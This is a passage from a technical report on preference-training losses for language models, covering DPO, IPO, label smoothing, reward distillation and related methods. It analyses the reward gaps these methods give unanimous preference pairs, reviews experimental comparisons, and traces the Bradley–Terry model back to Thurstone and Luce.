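With λ = 1, the gap is 0.40 for one win, 1.63 for ten and 3.36 for a hundred. For large n, it grows more slowly than with pseudo-wins, because the penalty from a fictitious loss rises roughly in proportion to the gap, while this penalty rises with the square of the gap. Penalizing the squares of the two rewards has the same effect, because the rewards settle at Δ/2 and −Δ/2, whose squares add up to Δ²/2.

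These results assume that the developer sums the loss over all records, but developers usually minimize the average. For a dataset with one pair, averaging cancels n, and the penalty gives a gap of 0.40 however many raters agree. In a dataset of 100,000 records, a pair with one record has a weight of 1/100,000 in the average, so a penalty of Δ²/2 on every pair would hold its gap below 0.00001. As the dataset grows, the developer has to reduce λ to keep the regularization equally strong.

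### Hinge losses and hard limits

The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − Δ), is zero for any gap Δ of 1 or more, so all such gaps are equally good for a unanimous pair. Gradient descent that starts from a gap of zero stops once the gap reaches 1. SLiC, a preference-training method that Chowdhury and colleagues describe, applies this loss to βh and adds a separate regularization term. Without that term, h stops at 1/β, which is twice IPO's target.

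With the hinge loss, a single dissenting record makes the best gap unique, but its size is still 1. If a response wins a share p of its comparisons, with p between one half and 1, widening the gap up to 1 lowers the loss on the wins faster than it raises the loss on the dissenting records. Above 1, the loss on the wins is already zero, so widening the gap only raises the loss on the dissenting records. A 51% preference and a 99% preference therefore get the same gap, and the hinge loss discards the labels' information about the degree of disagreement.

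Limiting the rewards directly also keeps the gap finite. If every reward must lie between −B and B, a unanimous pair gets a gap of 2B. Zhu and colleagues discuss an older method, pessimistic maximum likelihood, whose guarantee depends on such a limit. It fits the rewards as usual and then subtracts an allowance for uncertainty, which is larger for responses with few comparisons. Without a limit, the fitted reward can be infinite, and subtracting a finite allowance leaves it infinite. In their simulation with unbounded rewards, this method overfitted, as plain maximum likelihood did.

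Asadi and colleagues add a penalty to DPO that keeps the product of the two responses' probabilities near its value under the reference policy. They added it because DPO often lowers both probabilities, but it also limits the gap. The winner's probability cannot exceed 1, so if the product stays fixed, the loser's cannot reach zero. The limit is looser when the responses are less likely under the reference policy. If the reference gave each a probability of 10⁻¹², h could still reach 55. Whole answers from a language model are usually far less likely than that, so the limit is too loose to prevent a large drop in the loser's probability.

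### Iterative data smoothing

Zhu and colleagues' own remedy, iterative data smoothing, moves every label part of the way towards the reward model's current prediction after each pass through the data. In their tests on neural networks, they moved each label 70% of the way. If the model gave a recorded winner a 60% chance of winning, the label would fall from 1 to 0.72 for the next pass.

The method relies on the reward gap changing faster for pairs with many records than for pairs with few. A pair with many records has a large effect on the rewards, so its gap should approach the right value before its labels have changed much. The gap for a pair with one record moves slowly, so its label should move to one half before the gap has grown.

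Zhu and colleagues describe this with two differential equations and prove that they have only one resting point, with a gap of 0 and a label of one half. The proof does not cover unanimous pairs. Let y be the label of such a pair, s the speed at which labels move, and kn the speed at which n records move the gap. The equations are then

dΔ/dt = kn · (y − σ(Δ)) and dy/dt = s · (σ(Δ) − y).

The gap rises in exact proportion to the fall in the label, so Δ/(kn) + y/s stays constant. Its value at the start is 1/s, because the gap is 0 and the label is 1. Training comes to rest when y = σ(Δ). Substituting this gives

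Δ = (kn/s) · σ(−Δ),

which is the equation for a squared penalty with λ = s/k. If k and s are equal, the final gap is 0.40 for one win, 1.63 for ten and 3.36 for a hundred. Iterative data smoothing therefore does what Zhu and colleagues intended for a unanimous pair, in that rarely compared pairs get smaller gaps, but it doesn't reduce those gaps to zero. The number of labels and the ratio of the two speeds set the size.

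The same calculation works when raters disagree about a pair. The algorithm moves each label towards the model's prediction for that record, and the final gap again equals the one a squared penalty would give. Zhu and colleagues' equations have a resting point of zero for these pairs because they move the labels of dissenting records towards the opposite prediction.

Their theorem also bounds the difference between the fitted probability and the observed share of wins at intermediate stages of training. When the share is 1, the bound is at least 1. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a unanimous pair.

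### Distillation from a reward model

Reward distillation, the method of Fisch and colleagues mentioned earlier, takes the target for each pair from a reward model's gap, Δ_RM:

loss = (Δ_RM − βh)².

The loss is lowest at h = Δ_RM/β. It does not use the raters' labels, so n matters only through its effect on the reward model. The developer can also train on pairs that nobody has compared, including new responses sampled from the model. Fisch and colleagues prove that if the pairs cover every possible response, the result is the best policy for the penalized RLHF objective with those rewards. The method takes less computation than reinforcement learning because the developer can compute all the reward scores once, before training the policy.

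They present IPO as the special case in which the winner's reward is 1 and the loser's is 0. Those rewards would set the target for h at 1/β, but IPO's target is 1/(2β), which corresponds to a reward difference of one half.

Distillation copies any exaggerated gap in the reward model. To guard against this, Fisch and colleagues propose training several reward models and choosing the policy pessimistically. They score each candidate policy by its improvement over the reference according to the reward model that rates it worst, minus the usual KL penalty, and choose the policy with the highest score.

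Suppose three reward models score the winner of a pair above the loser by 0.5, 2 and 7. Any policy that favours the winner improves least under the model with the gap of 0.5, so the pessimistic policy uses that gap. If one of the models scored the loser higher, any move away from the reference would lower the expected reward under at least one model, and the policy would stay at the reference. Using the smallest gap helps only if the models differ, and several models trained on the same unanimous label could all produce gaps that are too large.

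Theorem 2 of Fisch and colleagues also describes the solution as the policy closest to the reference, in forward KL divergence KL(π_ref ‖ π), among the best policies for each reward model. This is correct if the set of reward models includes every weighted average of its members, but it can fail for a short list of models. For example, if two models have gaps of −0.5 and 2 and the reference probabilities are equal, the theorem would give the best policy for −0.5, which scores below the reference under the other model.

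### Pessimistic DPO

The forward KL divergence averages log(π_ref(y)/π(y)) over responses that the reference produces. It becomes infinite if the policy gives any of them zero probability, while the usual reverse KL divergence stays finite. Fisch and colleagues add γ times the forward divergence to the DPO loss and call the result pessimistic DPO. The added term keeps the policy from reducing the loser's probability to zero and imposes a penalty that grows as the winner's probability falls.

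For two responses with equal reference probabilities, the forward divergence is

−½ log σ(h) − ½ log σ(−h) − log 2.

Apart from the constant, this is the loss from half a win for each response when β = 1. The penalty therefore works like γ/2 pseudo-wins on each side. If the developer adds up the loss over the n wins and counts the penalty once, the gap is

Δ = log(1 + 2n/γ).

At γ = 1, the gap is 1.10 after one win, 3.04 after ten and 5.30 after a hundred. Fisch and colleagues average the loss instead, so the gap for a single pair stays at 1.10 however many raters agree.

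They explain the term "pessimistic" by showing that, among all reward functions whose DPO loss is close to the minimum, the method selects the one whose best policy is nearest to the reference. In this example, a gap of 1.10 after one win has a loss of 0.29. All larger gaps, including an infinite one, have a lower loss, so they also belong to this set. The method selects the smallest gap in the set, and γ determines how small that gap is.

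At other values of β, the two forces balance for one win when

β · σ(−βh) = γ · (σ(h) − ½).

At β = 0.1, the split of probability between winner and loser depends heavily on γ. The winner gets 55% at γ = 1 and 93% at γ = 0.1. At γ = 0.01, the loser's probability is only about 2 × 10⁻¹³. A developer who lowers β therefore has to choose γ again, or the gap may be so large that keeping it finite makes no practical difference.

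### Soft labels

A soft label replaces the usual label of 1 with an estimated probability q that the winner is better. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) suggests two sources for q: the share of raters who chose the winner, or scores from an AI judge. The share of raters doesn't help with a unanimous pair, because it is still 1. A judge could give the comma a soft label of 0.6 and the correct diagnosis 0.99. Conservative DPO would then set gaps of 0.41 and 4.60, and the matching version of IPO would set h at 0.10/β and 0.49/β. The gaps would differ between pairs, but their sizes would depend on the judge's scores.

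The paper also argues against fitting soft labels exactly. It reports a simulation with 100 actions whose true rewards lie on a straight line. The training data had two peaks, one of them among actions with low rewards. Conservative DPO reproduced the preference probabilities accurately, but its policy's most likely action had a low reward, which is a problem for a model that always outputs its most likely response. DPO's policy put its probability on high-reward actions.

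The simulation, however, used β = 1 and took the training data's own distribution as the reference, which outweighed the rewards at the low-reward peak. A lower β would have shifted the policy towards higher rewards without making any gap infinite, so the finite gaps did not cause the problem.

The alternative that the paper proposes, geometric averaging, multiplies h by 2q − 1 inside the DPO loss:

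loss = −log σ(β(2q − 1)h).

A soft label of one half makes the factor zero, so a tied pair has no effect on training. For any q above one half, the loss still falls as h grows, and the gap diverges. The factor has the same effect as a smaller β. With β = 1, a soft label of 0.55 acts like β = 0.1, so h grows more slowly at first but reaches 46 at t = 10,000, compared with 9.2 for a label of 1. Under geometric averaging, weaker preferences therefore move the policy less only if training stops early enough.

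*DPO-PRO* allows for errors in the estimated preference probabilities and shows that this amounts to penalizing overconfidence where the preference signal is weak. A unanimous vote looks like the strongest possible signal, so the penalty probably has little effect on such a pair unless a judge supplies a lower probability.

### Ties

Raters could also report that two responses are about equally good. Chen and colleagues replace the Bradley–Terry model in DPO with two older models that allow ties, one by Rao and Kupper and one by Davidson. A tie pulls the gap towards zero, while a win still pushes it up, however large it already is.

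They set the Davidson model so that evenly matched responses tie half the time. The probability of a win is then σ(Δ/2)², and the probability of a tie is 2σ(Δ/2)σ(−Δ/2), as if each comparison consisted of two independent rounds and a tie meant one round each. After n wins, k ties and no losses, the best gap is

Δ = 2 log((2n + k)/k).

One win and one tie give a gap of 2.20, and 99 wins and one tie give a gap of 10.6. A single tie makes the gap finite, but with no ties it is still infinite. Allowing ties would therefore help with the comma example if some raters chose a tie, and it would not change pairs with a clear winner.

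### Adaptive margins

Rho weights the DPO loss by σ(cΔ_RM)/σ(Δ_RM), where Δ_RM is a reward model's gap. The coefficient c is above 1 for pairs with small gaps and below 1 for pairs with large gaps. Rho proves that the best implicit reward gap is then cΔ_RM, which looks like a finite target for every pair.

The proof assumes that wins and losses occur in the proportions the reward model predicts. A unanimous pair has only wins, and multiplying its loss by a positive weight changes the speed of training but doesn't create a minimum. If the reward model agrees with the label, the weight lies between one half and 2. Because the gap grows as log t, such a weight changes the gap by at most about 0.7 after a long run.

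The target also fails for large gaps when the data do contain losses. To keep training stable, Rho sets the weight to 1 for any record that contradicts the reward model by more than a threshold. For a pair with Δ_RM = 10, c = 0.2 and a threshold of 7, the target is 2, but the full weight on these records moves the minimum of the loss to 9.87. The method therefore barely reduces the largest gaps, which it was meant to dampen.

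Rho compares the method with β-DPO, which adjusts β for each batch of records and samples records less often if their log-ratio gap is far from a typical value. This filter can nearly stop a unanimous pair's gap from growing once it is far larger than the others. The gap's size then depends on the typical value the filter uses.

### The test case compared

The table lists the reward gaps for one pair with n wins and no losses. It assumes equal reference probabilities for pessimistic DPO, and a training loss summed over the n records.

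| Method | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 | What sets the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, DPO | infinite | infinite | infinite | – |
| IPO | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | A constant |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 | A constant |
| Error model, 10% random answers | infinite | infinite | infinite | – |
| Robust DPO | infinite | infinite | infinite | – |
| One pseudo-win on each side | 0.69 | 2.40 | 4.62 | A constant and the number of labels |
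| Squared penalty, λ = 1 | 0.40 | 1.63 | 3.36 | A constant and the number of labels |
| Hinge loss | 1 or more | 1 or more | 1 or more | A constant and the starting point |
| Iterative data smoothing, k = s | 0.40 | 1.63 | 3.36 | The number of labels and the training speeds |
| Reward distillation | Δ_RM | Δ_RM | Δ_RM | A reward model |
| Pessimistic DPO, β = γ = 1 | 1.10 | 3.04 | 5.30 | A constant and the number of labels |
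| Conservative DPO, soft label q from a judge | log(q/(1 − q)) | log(q/(1 − q)) | log(q/(1 − q)) | An AI judge |
| Geometric averaging, q above 0.5 | infinite | infinite | infinite | – |
| Rho's adaptive weights | infinite | infinite | infinite | – |

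## Tests on language models

The values in that table apply when training adjusts just one pair's gap. Only experiments can show how large the gaps become when a language model trains on thousands of pairs for a limited time, and whether a loss that keeps the gaps finite produces a better model.

### How common unanimous pairs are

Nearly every pair in these experiments has only one recorded preference, so it is unanimous. Fisch and colleagues expect real preference data to have "one (or at most a few)" labels per pair. *Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and Baral, 2024) describes a widely used version of UltraFeedback as having 63,000 pairs, each with one selected and one rejected response. This format has no field for vote counts.

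In other datasets, as with the OLMo 3 pairs, the winner is known before anyone compares the responses. In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) used 7,000 German and 9,290 Russian examples of machine translations that professional editors had corrected, and counted the corrected version as the winner. *PORT* (2024), which is about training models to reason, describes pairs made by corrupting digits in solutions to mathematics problems, with the corrupted solution always counted as the loser.

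Berger and colleagues chose IPO over DPO because their preferences were deterministic. They did not train a DPO model for comparison, so their results cannot show whether the choice helped. The results do show that a finite target does not by itself ensure good translations. The base model translated poorly into Russian, often translating its instructions instead of the source text, and IPO raised its score on an automatic quality measure only from 65.1 to 72.9. Ordinary fine-tuning on the corrected translations raised it to 93.6, and fine-tuning followed by IPO raised it to 94.4. IPO widens the gap between two translations, but a model that was unlikely to produce either one can remain so. IPO also had few useful Russian pairs to train on, because the editors had left 57% of the translations unchanged. In those pairs the winner and loser are the same text, so h is always zero and training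 on them with IPO or DPO does not change the model.

### How large the gaps become

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, measured the gaps at the end of training. They took a 770-million-parameter language model that had already learned to summarize from human-written examples and trained it on pairs of summaries, using DPO in one run and a squared loss like IPO's in another. In the last batch of the DPO run, the average log-ratio gap h was 73.2.

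DPO did best at β = 0.1, which would make the implicit reward gap βh about 7.3, given the final h of 73.2. The reported curvature of the DPO loss at this point, 0.00066, equals σ(7.32) · σ(−7.32), so the measurement seems to come from a run at that β. A reward gap of 7.3 predicts that about one rater in 1,500 would prefer the other summary, but people who compare summaries disagree far more often. The gap is far from infinite, but this hardly matters for the policy, because this h multiplies the winner's odds against the loser by about 6 × 10³¹. Removing the reference policy from the loss barely changed the final h, which was 72.9.

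With the squared loss, the average h was only 4.7. Agarwal and colleagues write this loss as (βh − 1)², so its target for h is 1/β, twice the target in the original version of IPO. Their main results for this loss use β = 0.5, where the target is 2. If the measurement comes from the same run, the average h was more than twice its target. This can happen when pairs share parameters, because a step that widens the gap for one pair also changes the gaps for others.

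A Gemini model compared the summaries with those of the model before preference training. DPO's summaries improved until about step 2,000 and then became much worse. Summaries from the model trained with the squared loss improved at a similar rate at first and then stayed near their peak quality. DPO sharply lowered the log-probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected summaries, and it lowered the rejected ones more. The squared loss lowered both only mildly.

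Agarwal and colleagues explain the difference by the curvature of the two losses. When h is already 73, raising it to 100 at β = 0.1 lowers the DPO loss by only about 0.0006, so policies with very different gaps can all have a loss close to the minimum. The squared loss has a constant curvature of 2, so any policy with a nearly minimal loss must have gaps close to the best ones. Their theorem assumes that no gap exceeds some limit R, and it bounds the distance between the trained policy and the best one. The bound grows as the curvature shrinks. For DPO it worsens exponentially as R increases, as does Chowdhury and colleagues' guarantee for robust DPO.

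Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, reproduced the fall in the probability of preferred responses with a small neural network that chose among ten responses to each of four prompts. A simulated rater always preferred the correct response, so every preference was deterministic. During 500 passes of DPO training, the probability of the preferred responses rose and then fell, while two responses that appeared in no comparison gained probability.

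They attribute this to unequal gradients. As the loser's probability approaches zero, the derivative of the loss with respect to that probability grows without limit if β is below 1, while the derivative with respect to the winner's probability shrinks to zero. But this imbalance depends on taking derivatives with respect to probabilities. A neural network adjusts scores, which correspond to log-probabilities, and the derivatives with respect to the two log-probabilities are always equal in size and shrink as the gap grows. Shared parameters are a more likely cause, as in the bag-of-words model.

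### Decline during the first pass

Agarwal and colleagues' results suggest that DPO keeps widening the gaps until the policy breaks down. Other experiments show that a policy can get worse much earlier than this account predicts.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC's hinge loss, each at seven values of β, and evaluated the models during and after a single pass through the data. GPT-4 judged each model's summaries against those in the dataset.

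For all three losses, the model's win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference, a pattern called over-optimization. With a low β, most models did best after a quarter of the pass and then declined.

After a quarter of one pass, the model has seen no pair twice. Each new pair has a label that the model has not fitted, and if the model is overconfident, the labels that contradict it raise the loss. The decline therefore can't come from repeatedly fitting the same unanimous labels. Zhu and colleagues' reward models began to overfit only after one or two full passes.

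A low β is one likely cause. At β = 0.01, even a correct reward gap of 1.10 requires an h of 110. Rafailov and colleagues emphasize another cause, that the loss places almost no constraint on responses outside the dataset. When they trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences, all three losses, including those with finite targets, moved substantial probability to other sequences.

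Rafailov and colleagues wrote the hinge loss and IPO with the same target, βh = 1, but the hinge loss performed much like DPO, while IPO was less prone to over-optimization and stayed closer to the reference. Of the two, only IPO pulls a gap back when it exceeds the target. In a model with shared parameters, where gaps easily overshoot, this pull seems to matter more than having a minimum at a finite gap. Part of IPO's advantage may also come from comparing methods at equal β, since DPO keeps widening the gap beyond βh = 1.

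Model size also mattered. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from the reference and began to decline almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no over-optimization. These models are far smaller than those large developers train in 2026, so the decline may be milder in current models.

The policy's final distance from the reference and the quality of its summaries both clearly depended on β, including for DPO. A single pass over the training data evidently stops far short of DPO's limit for unanimous pairs, at a point where β still controls the policy.

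Training statistics are a poor guide to when to stop training. For DPO and the hinge loss, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between how accurately a policy's implicit rewards ranked the pairs and how often its summaries won. A drop in the probability of the preferred responses was also an unreliable warning, because the summaries improved during the first part of the drop.

Saeidi and colleagues found a similar benefit from short training when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on different numbers of UltraFeedback pairs. All four methods they tested, including IPO and DPO, did best with between 1,000 and 10,000 pairs. If infinite gaps were the main reason to stop early, IPO should have gained more from additional data.

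### The summarization experiment with length bias

Fisch and colleagues tested what happens when the training pairs misrepresent what raters want. They trained a reward model on human comparisons of summaries and used it as an oracle, treating its scores as the truth. They used the oracle to relabel every pair and later to score the trained policies. If they always labeled the higher-scoring summary as preferred, as is usual in relabeling, every preference in the experiment was deterministic.

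The oracle preferred the longer summary in 61% of the pairs, where "longer" means having at least 10% more tokens. Fisch and colleagues then selected seven training sets of 30,000 pairs each, in which the longer summary won 20%, 30% and so on up to 80% of the time. Every label matched the oracle's preference, so the bias came only from the choice of pairs.

They trained a small PaLM 2 model on each set with six methods:

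- DPO
- IPO
- pessimistic DPO
- distillation from one reward model
- pessimistic distillation from one reward model
- pessimistic distillation from five reward models, which they trained on subsets where the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time.

Each policy trained for 10,000 steps of 16 pairs, or a little over five passes through its dataset. The tests covered seven values of β from 0.01 to 100 for DPO and its variants, and seven from 0.01 to 25 for IPO. The best setting and the best point in training were chosen on separate validation data, so a method that got worse late in training could still do well.

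| Share of pairs won by the longer summary | Result |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | All three distillation methods beat DPO and IPO, and the version with five reward models was generally the best |
| More than 60% | Distillation from one reward model was the best and beat DPO and IPO |

Every policy improved on the model before preference training, even when the bias favored shorter summaries and the oracle tended to score longer ones higher. The differences between distillation and the two standard methods were statistically significant in both rows.

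IPO was vulnerable to misleading data despite its finite target. Pessimistic DPO, which also has a finite best gap but uses no reward model, showed no benefit over the distillation methods, and Fisch and colleagues conclude that the distillation loss itself is important. The reward model seems to help by supplying better targets, which would be useful even if the alternative gap were finite.

The method with five reward models could also help offset a length bias in the training data. When the data favoured short summaries, the reward model that best matched the policy was often one trained on a subset that favoured long ones. This works only if the developer already suspects a length bias and can build subsets to counteract it.

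The best β also depended on the data, and was higher when the training set favoured short summaries. The policy did better by staying closer to the reference when the pairs were misleading. The KL penalty worked even for DPO because training ended, or the researchers chose a checkpoint, before the reward gaps had grown too large.

On a dataset of helpful answers with no added bias, the differences nearly disappeared. A Gemini judge preferred DPO's answers to the starting model's 64.2% of the time, compared with 65.6% for distillation from one reward model and 65.8% for the version with five. In a direct comparison, distillation from one reward model and DPO each won 48.2% of the time. The version with five beat DPO by 49.7% to 46.9%.

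### DPO against IPO on general tasks

Summaries are short and similar to each other. Other studies compare DPO and IPO on mathematics and conversation, mostly with models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, scored here as the percentage solved. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores a model's answers from 0 to 10. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answers to those of a fixed opponent, and the AlpacaEval 2 figure is corrected for length.

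| Study | Training | Test | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeidi and colleagues | From a pretrained model | GSM8K | 36.0 | 19.9 |
| Saeidi and colleagues | From a fine-tuned model | GSM8K | 30.6 | 31.3 |
| Saeidi and colleagues | From an instruction-tuned model | GSM8K | 33.6 | 38.1 |
| Saeidi and colleagues | From an instruction-tuned model | MT-Bench | 7.51 | 7.60 |
| *PORT* | On solutions with corrupted digits | GSM8K | 58.9 | 56.4 |
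| Yang and colleagues | From an instruction-tuned model | AlpacaEval 2 | 25.1 | 20.4 |
| Yang and colleagues | From an instruction-tuned model | Arena-Hard | 28.9 | 26.9 |

Several of these differences are too small to mean much. The GSM8K test set has 1,319 problems, so chance can easily produce a difference of two or three points between equally good models. That is enough to explain both the *PORT* result and Saeidi and colleagues' result for the fine-tuned model. MT-Bench has only 160 answers, and a difference of 0.09 is well within its noise. On Arena-Hard, the 90% confidence intervals overlap.

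The remaining differences do not consistently favor one method. In Saeidi and colleagues' experiments, the share of problems IPO solved was 16 percentage points lower than DPO's when training began from the pretrained model, but over four points higher when it began from the instruction-tuned one. Both cases used the same loss functions, preference data and β.

*PORT* is the most relevant of these tests, because the winner of every pair is fixed in advance and the two solutions are nearly identical. Under the bag-of-words model, DPO lowers the winner's probability fastest for such pairs. Yet DPO scored highest of the four methods, after extensive tuning of each. DPO may still have lowered the winners' probabilities, but any damage was too small to put it behind IPO.

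In Yang and colleagues' comparison, the three methods that scored highest on AlpacaEval 2 all use losses with no finite minimum for a unanimous pair. They were DPO, a variant called SimPO, and the team's own method, which subtracts a margin from βh inside the logistic loss. The hinge loss scored 15.1, barely above the 13.5 the model scored before preference training. But two other logistic methods also scored below IPO, so whether the best gap was infinite didn't determine the ranking.

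The most systematic comparison is by Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They tested eight methods with the same starting models and data, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each setup. Their main experiments used Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, on summarization and on UltraFeedback. They also tested Mistral 7B, and Qwen models of up to 14 billion parameters on mathematics. They found that, after tuning, "all methods perform similarly or worse than DPO".

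Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that the most important difference among the methods is whether the loss is pairwise or pointwise. A pairwise loss, such as DPO or IPO, depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. A pointwise loss pushes the winner's score up and the loser's score down separately. The pairwise losses did better, mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty for the model. On other tasks, the methods were hard to tell apart.

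Pairwise and pointwise losses can each have finite or infinite best gaps. Among the pairwise losses, IPO has a finite best gap and DPO has an infinite one. Among the pointwise losses, Cal-DPO has a finite best gap because it adds squared terms that pull the winner's log-ratio towards 1/(2β) and the loser's towards −1/(2β). The simplest pointwise loss has an infinite best gap. Neither IPO nor Cal-DPO beat a well-tuned DPO, though both should have stood out in their groups if finite gaps brought a large benefit.

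The result also counts against the argument that DPO fails because it ignores the winner's own probability, since pointwise losses take that probability into account and did worse.

### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of β. Saeidi and colleagues used 0.1 for every method, but IPO at 0.1 behaves like DPO at about 0.4 on close pairs. Agarwal and colleagues tried only 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, and DPO did best at 0.1, so a lower value might have been better. Saeidi and colleagues also used an IPO target half as large as the one used by Agarwal and colleagues and by Rafailov and colleagues at the same β.

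A larger discrepancy can arise if a study averages log-probabilities over a response's tokens. Gorbatovski and colleagues note that averaging often makes training more stable, although standard DPO uses the total. For two responses of 100 tokens at β = 0.1, IPO's target for the total h is 5 if the loss uses totals, but 500 if it uses averages. If a comparison averaged for IPO but not for DPO, IPO's penalty on these responses would be a hundred times weaker than the same β gives with totals.

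Agarwal and colleagues probably saw such a clear advantage for the squared loss because they followed each run well past DPO's peak. Fisch and colleagues picked the best checkpoint for each method, so later declines had little effect on their comparison. A developer who can evaluate the model often during training needs to know how good DPO is at its peak, while one who has to fix the number of steps in advance would benefit from IPO's stability even if both methods peak at the same quality.

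Fisch and colleagues found large differences between methods when the preference pairs were biased and small ones when they were not. Most of the general comparisons use UltraFeedback without deliberately biasing it, so they are unlikely to show how well a method resists misleading pairs.

Together, the experiments support the claim that IPO is more stable when training goes on too long. They do not show that it produces better models once the developer has tuned β and the stopping point for both methods.

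### A test for unanimous pairs

None of these studies isolates the effect of unanimity. Almost all of their pairs are unanimous, so they lack a comparison group in which raters sometimes disagree. Comparing DPO with IPO doesn't isolate the effect either, because the two losses also differ in how they treat close preferences, overshooting and the scale of β.

A better test would keep the loss the same and change only the disagreement in the data. Researchers could sample labels using a reward model's Bradley–Terry probabilities, as Zhu and colleagues did. They would draw ten labels for each pair and discard pairs whose labels split evenly. One training set would keep all ten labels, and the other would replace them with ten copies of the majority label. Both sets would have the same texts, number of records and majority winner for each pair, but only the second would lack dissenting labels.

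For a pair with a true probability of 0.8, the reward gap that minimizes DPO's loss would be around 1.4 in the first set and infinite in the second. The ten labels would still be unanimous by chance 11% of the time, so the researchers would need to remove those pairs or draw more labels. IPO's target gap would also grow, from about 0.3/β to 0.5/β, but choosing β separately for each set could compensate. If infinite gaps are seriously harmful, DPO should perform much worse on the second set than on the first, even at its best β and stopping point, while IPO should perform about equally well on both.

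The researchers would also need to record h for each pair during training, on both the training pairs and new ones, and compare the policies at equal distances from the reference policy. Otherwise a loss could look safer only because it moves the policy less. Labeling would take little compute, since a reward model supplies the labels. Most of the compute would go to the training runs, because each loss needs its own search over β on each dataset.

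## Choice noise as the unit of reward

Even if that test showed that infinite gaps do serious harm, a developer would still not know how large the gaps should be, because that depends on what a reward gap measures. So far this report has treated the Bradley–Terry model as an assumption about probabilities. The model also follows from a simple account of how people compare things, in which the unit of the gap is the noise in their choices.

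### From noisy utilities to reward gaps

Let u(y) be the utility of response y, or how much a rater values it. The rater perceives the values of two responses, y and y′, with random error, as u(y) + sε and u(y′) + sε′. The terms ε and ε′ are independent, and the noise scale s sets the typical size of the errors. The rater picks whichever response seems better at that moment. Economists call this a random utility model.

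Suppose each error stays below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)), which is the double exponential distribution. Write d = (u(y) − u(y′))/s, so that the rater picks y when ε′ is less than ε + d. For a given ε, this happens with probability exp(−e^(−d) · v), where v = e^(−ε). Over all possible errors, v has an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the average of exp(−e^(−d) · v) is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). The result is

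P(y beats y′) = σ((u(y) − u(y′))/s).

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a reward gap of

Δ = (u(y) − u(y′))/s.

Multiplying the utilities and s by the same number does not change the choice probabilities, so comparisons determine only the ratio of the utility difference to the noise.

| Utility difference | Noise scale s | Reward gap Δ | Probability of choosing the better response |
|---|---|---|---|
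| 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 73% |
| 100 | 250 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 0.01 | 0 | infinite | 100% |

In the last row the raters care very little, but they never make a mistake, and the gap is infinite because s is zero.

The same ambiguity arises in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026), which measures how reliably a decision-maker, such as a language model, chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Its sensitivity parameter is 1/s in the notation used here. Multiplying every utility by a constant has the same effect as multiplying the sensitivity by that constant, so Helzner fixes the scale by giving the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. If every recorded choice is the best available one, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the sensitivity is then infinite, which means the noise scale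 is zero. The Bradley–Terry model fixes the noise instead, so it fits the same choices equally well with an infinite reward gap.

### Thurstone, Luce and the origin of the unit

The psychologist Louis Thurstone made noise the unit of preference in the 1920s. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, assumes that an object makes a slightly different impression on each occasion, and that these impressions follow a normal distribution. The distance between the average impressions of two objects is then

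S₁ − S₂ = x · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two impressions, r is the correlation between them, and x is the share of judgments in favour of the first object, converted into standard deviations. A share of 84%, for example, gives x = 1. In the simplest version, which Thurstone calls Case V, the standard deviations are equal and r is zero. With the common standard deviation as the unit, the distance is 1.41x.

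Thurstone argues in *A Mental Unit of Measurement* that qualities such as the excellence of handwriting do not come in amounts that anyone could count or add up. They can be spaced only by how often people confuse one level with another, so the natural unit is the spread of people's impressions.

But this unit can vary from object to object. Thurstone (1927), in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, imagines three handwriting specimens, A, B and C, in order of increasing quality. The standard deviation of judges' estimates of quality is one and a half times as large for B as for A, and one and a half times as large for C as for B. B is better than A by one standard deviation of A, and C is better than B by one standard deviation of B. In both comparisons 71% of judges pick the better specimen, although the second difference in quality is one and a half times as large as the first.

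R. Duncan Luce reached the logistic formula in 1959 without mentioning noise. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2021), in *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery*, restate the theorem. It has two conditions:

- Each option has some chance of beating any other.
- The odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer.

The probability of choosing an option is then proportional to e^v, where v is the option's value, and the values are unique up to an added constant. Their scale appears fixed only because they are already in units of noise. The first condition also rules out deterministic preferences, so an infinite gap lies outside the theorem. This restriction matters because choice data almost always include options that nobody picks, as Horan points out in *Extended Luce Rules*, a paper on versions of Luce's model that allow probabilities of zero.

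Yellott's *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (1977) connects the two traditions through the double exponential distribution used in the derivation above. Economists know the combined model from Daniel McFadden's 1970s work on discrete choice. According to Alós-Ferrer and Mihm's *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, anyone who fits a logistic regression to choices assumes Luce's rule, whether or not they say so. This includes developers who train reward models.

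### Noise that differs between pairs

If all pairs shared a single noise scale, their gaps would at least be comparable, so a gap twice as large would mean a utility difference twice as large. In *Moderate Utility*, He and Natenzon (2023) study a more general model that includes many standard models of choice as special cases. In their model, the choice probability depends on the utility difference divided by a distance specific to the pair, which reflects how hard the two options are to compare.

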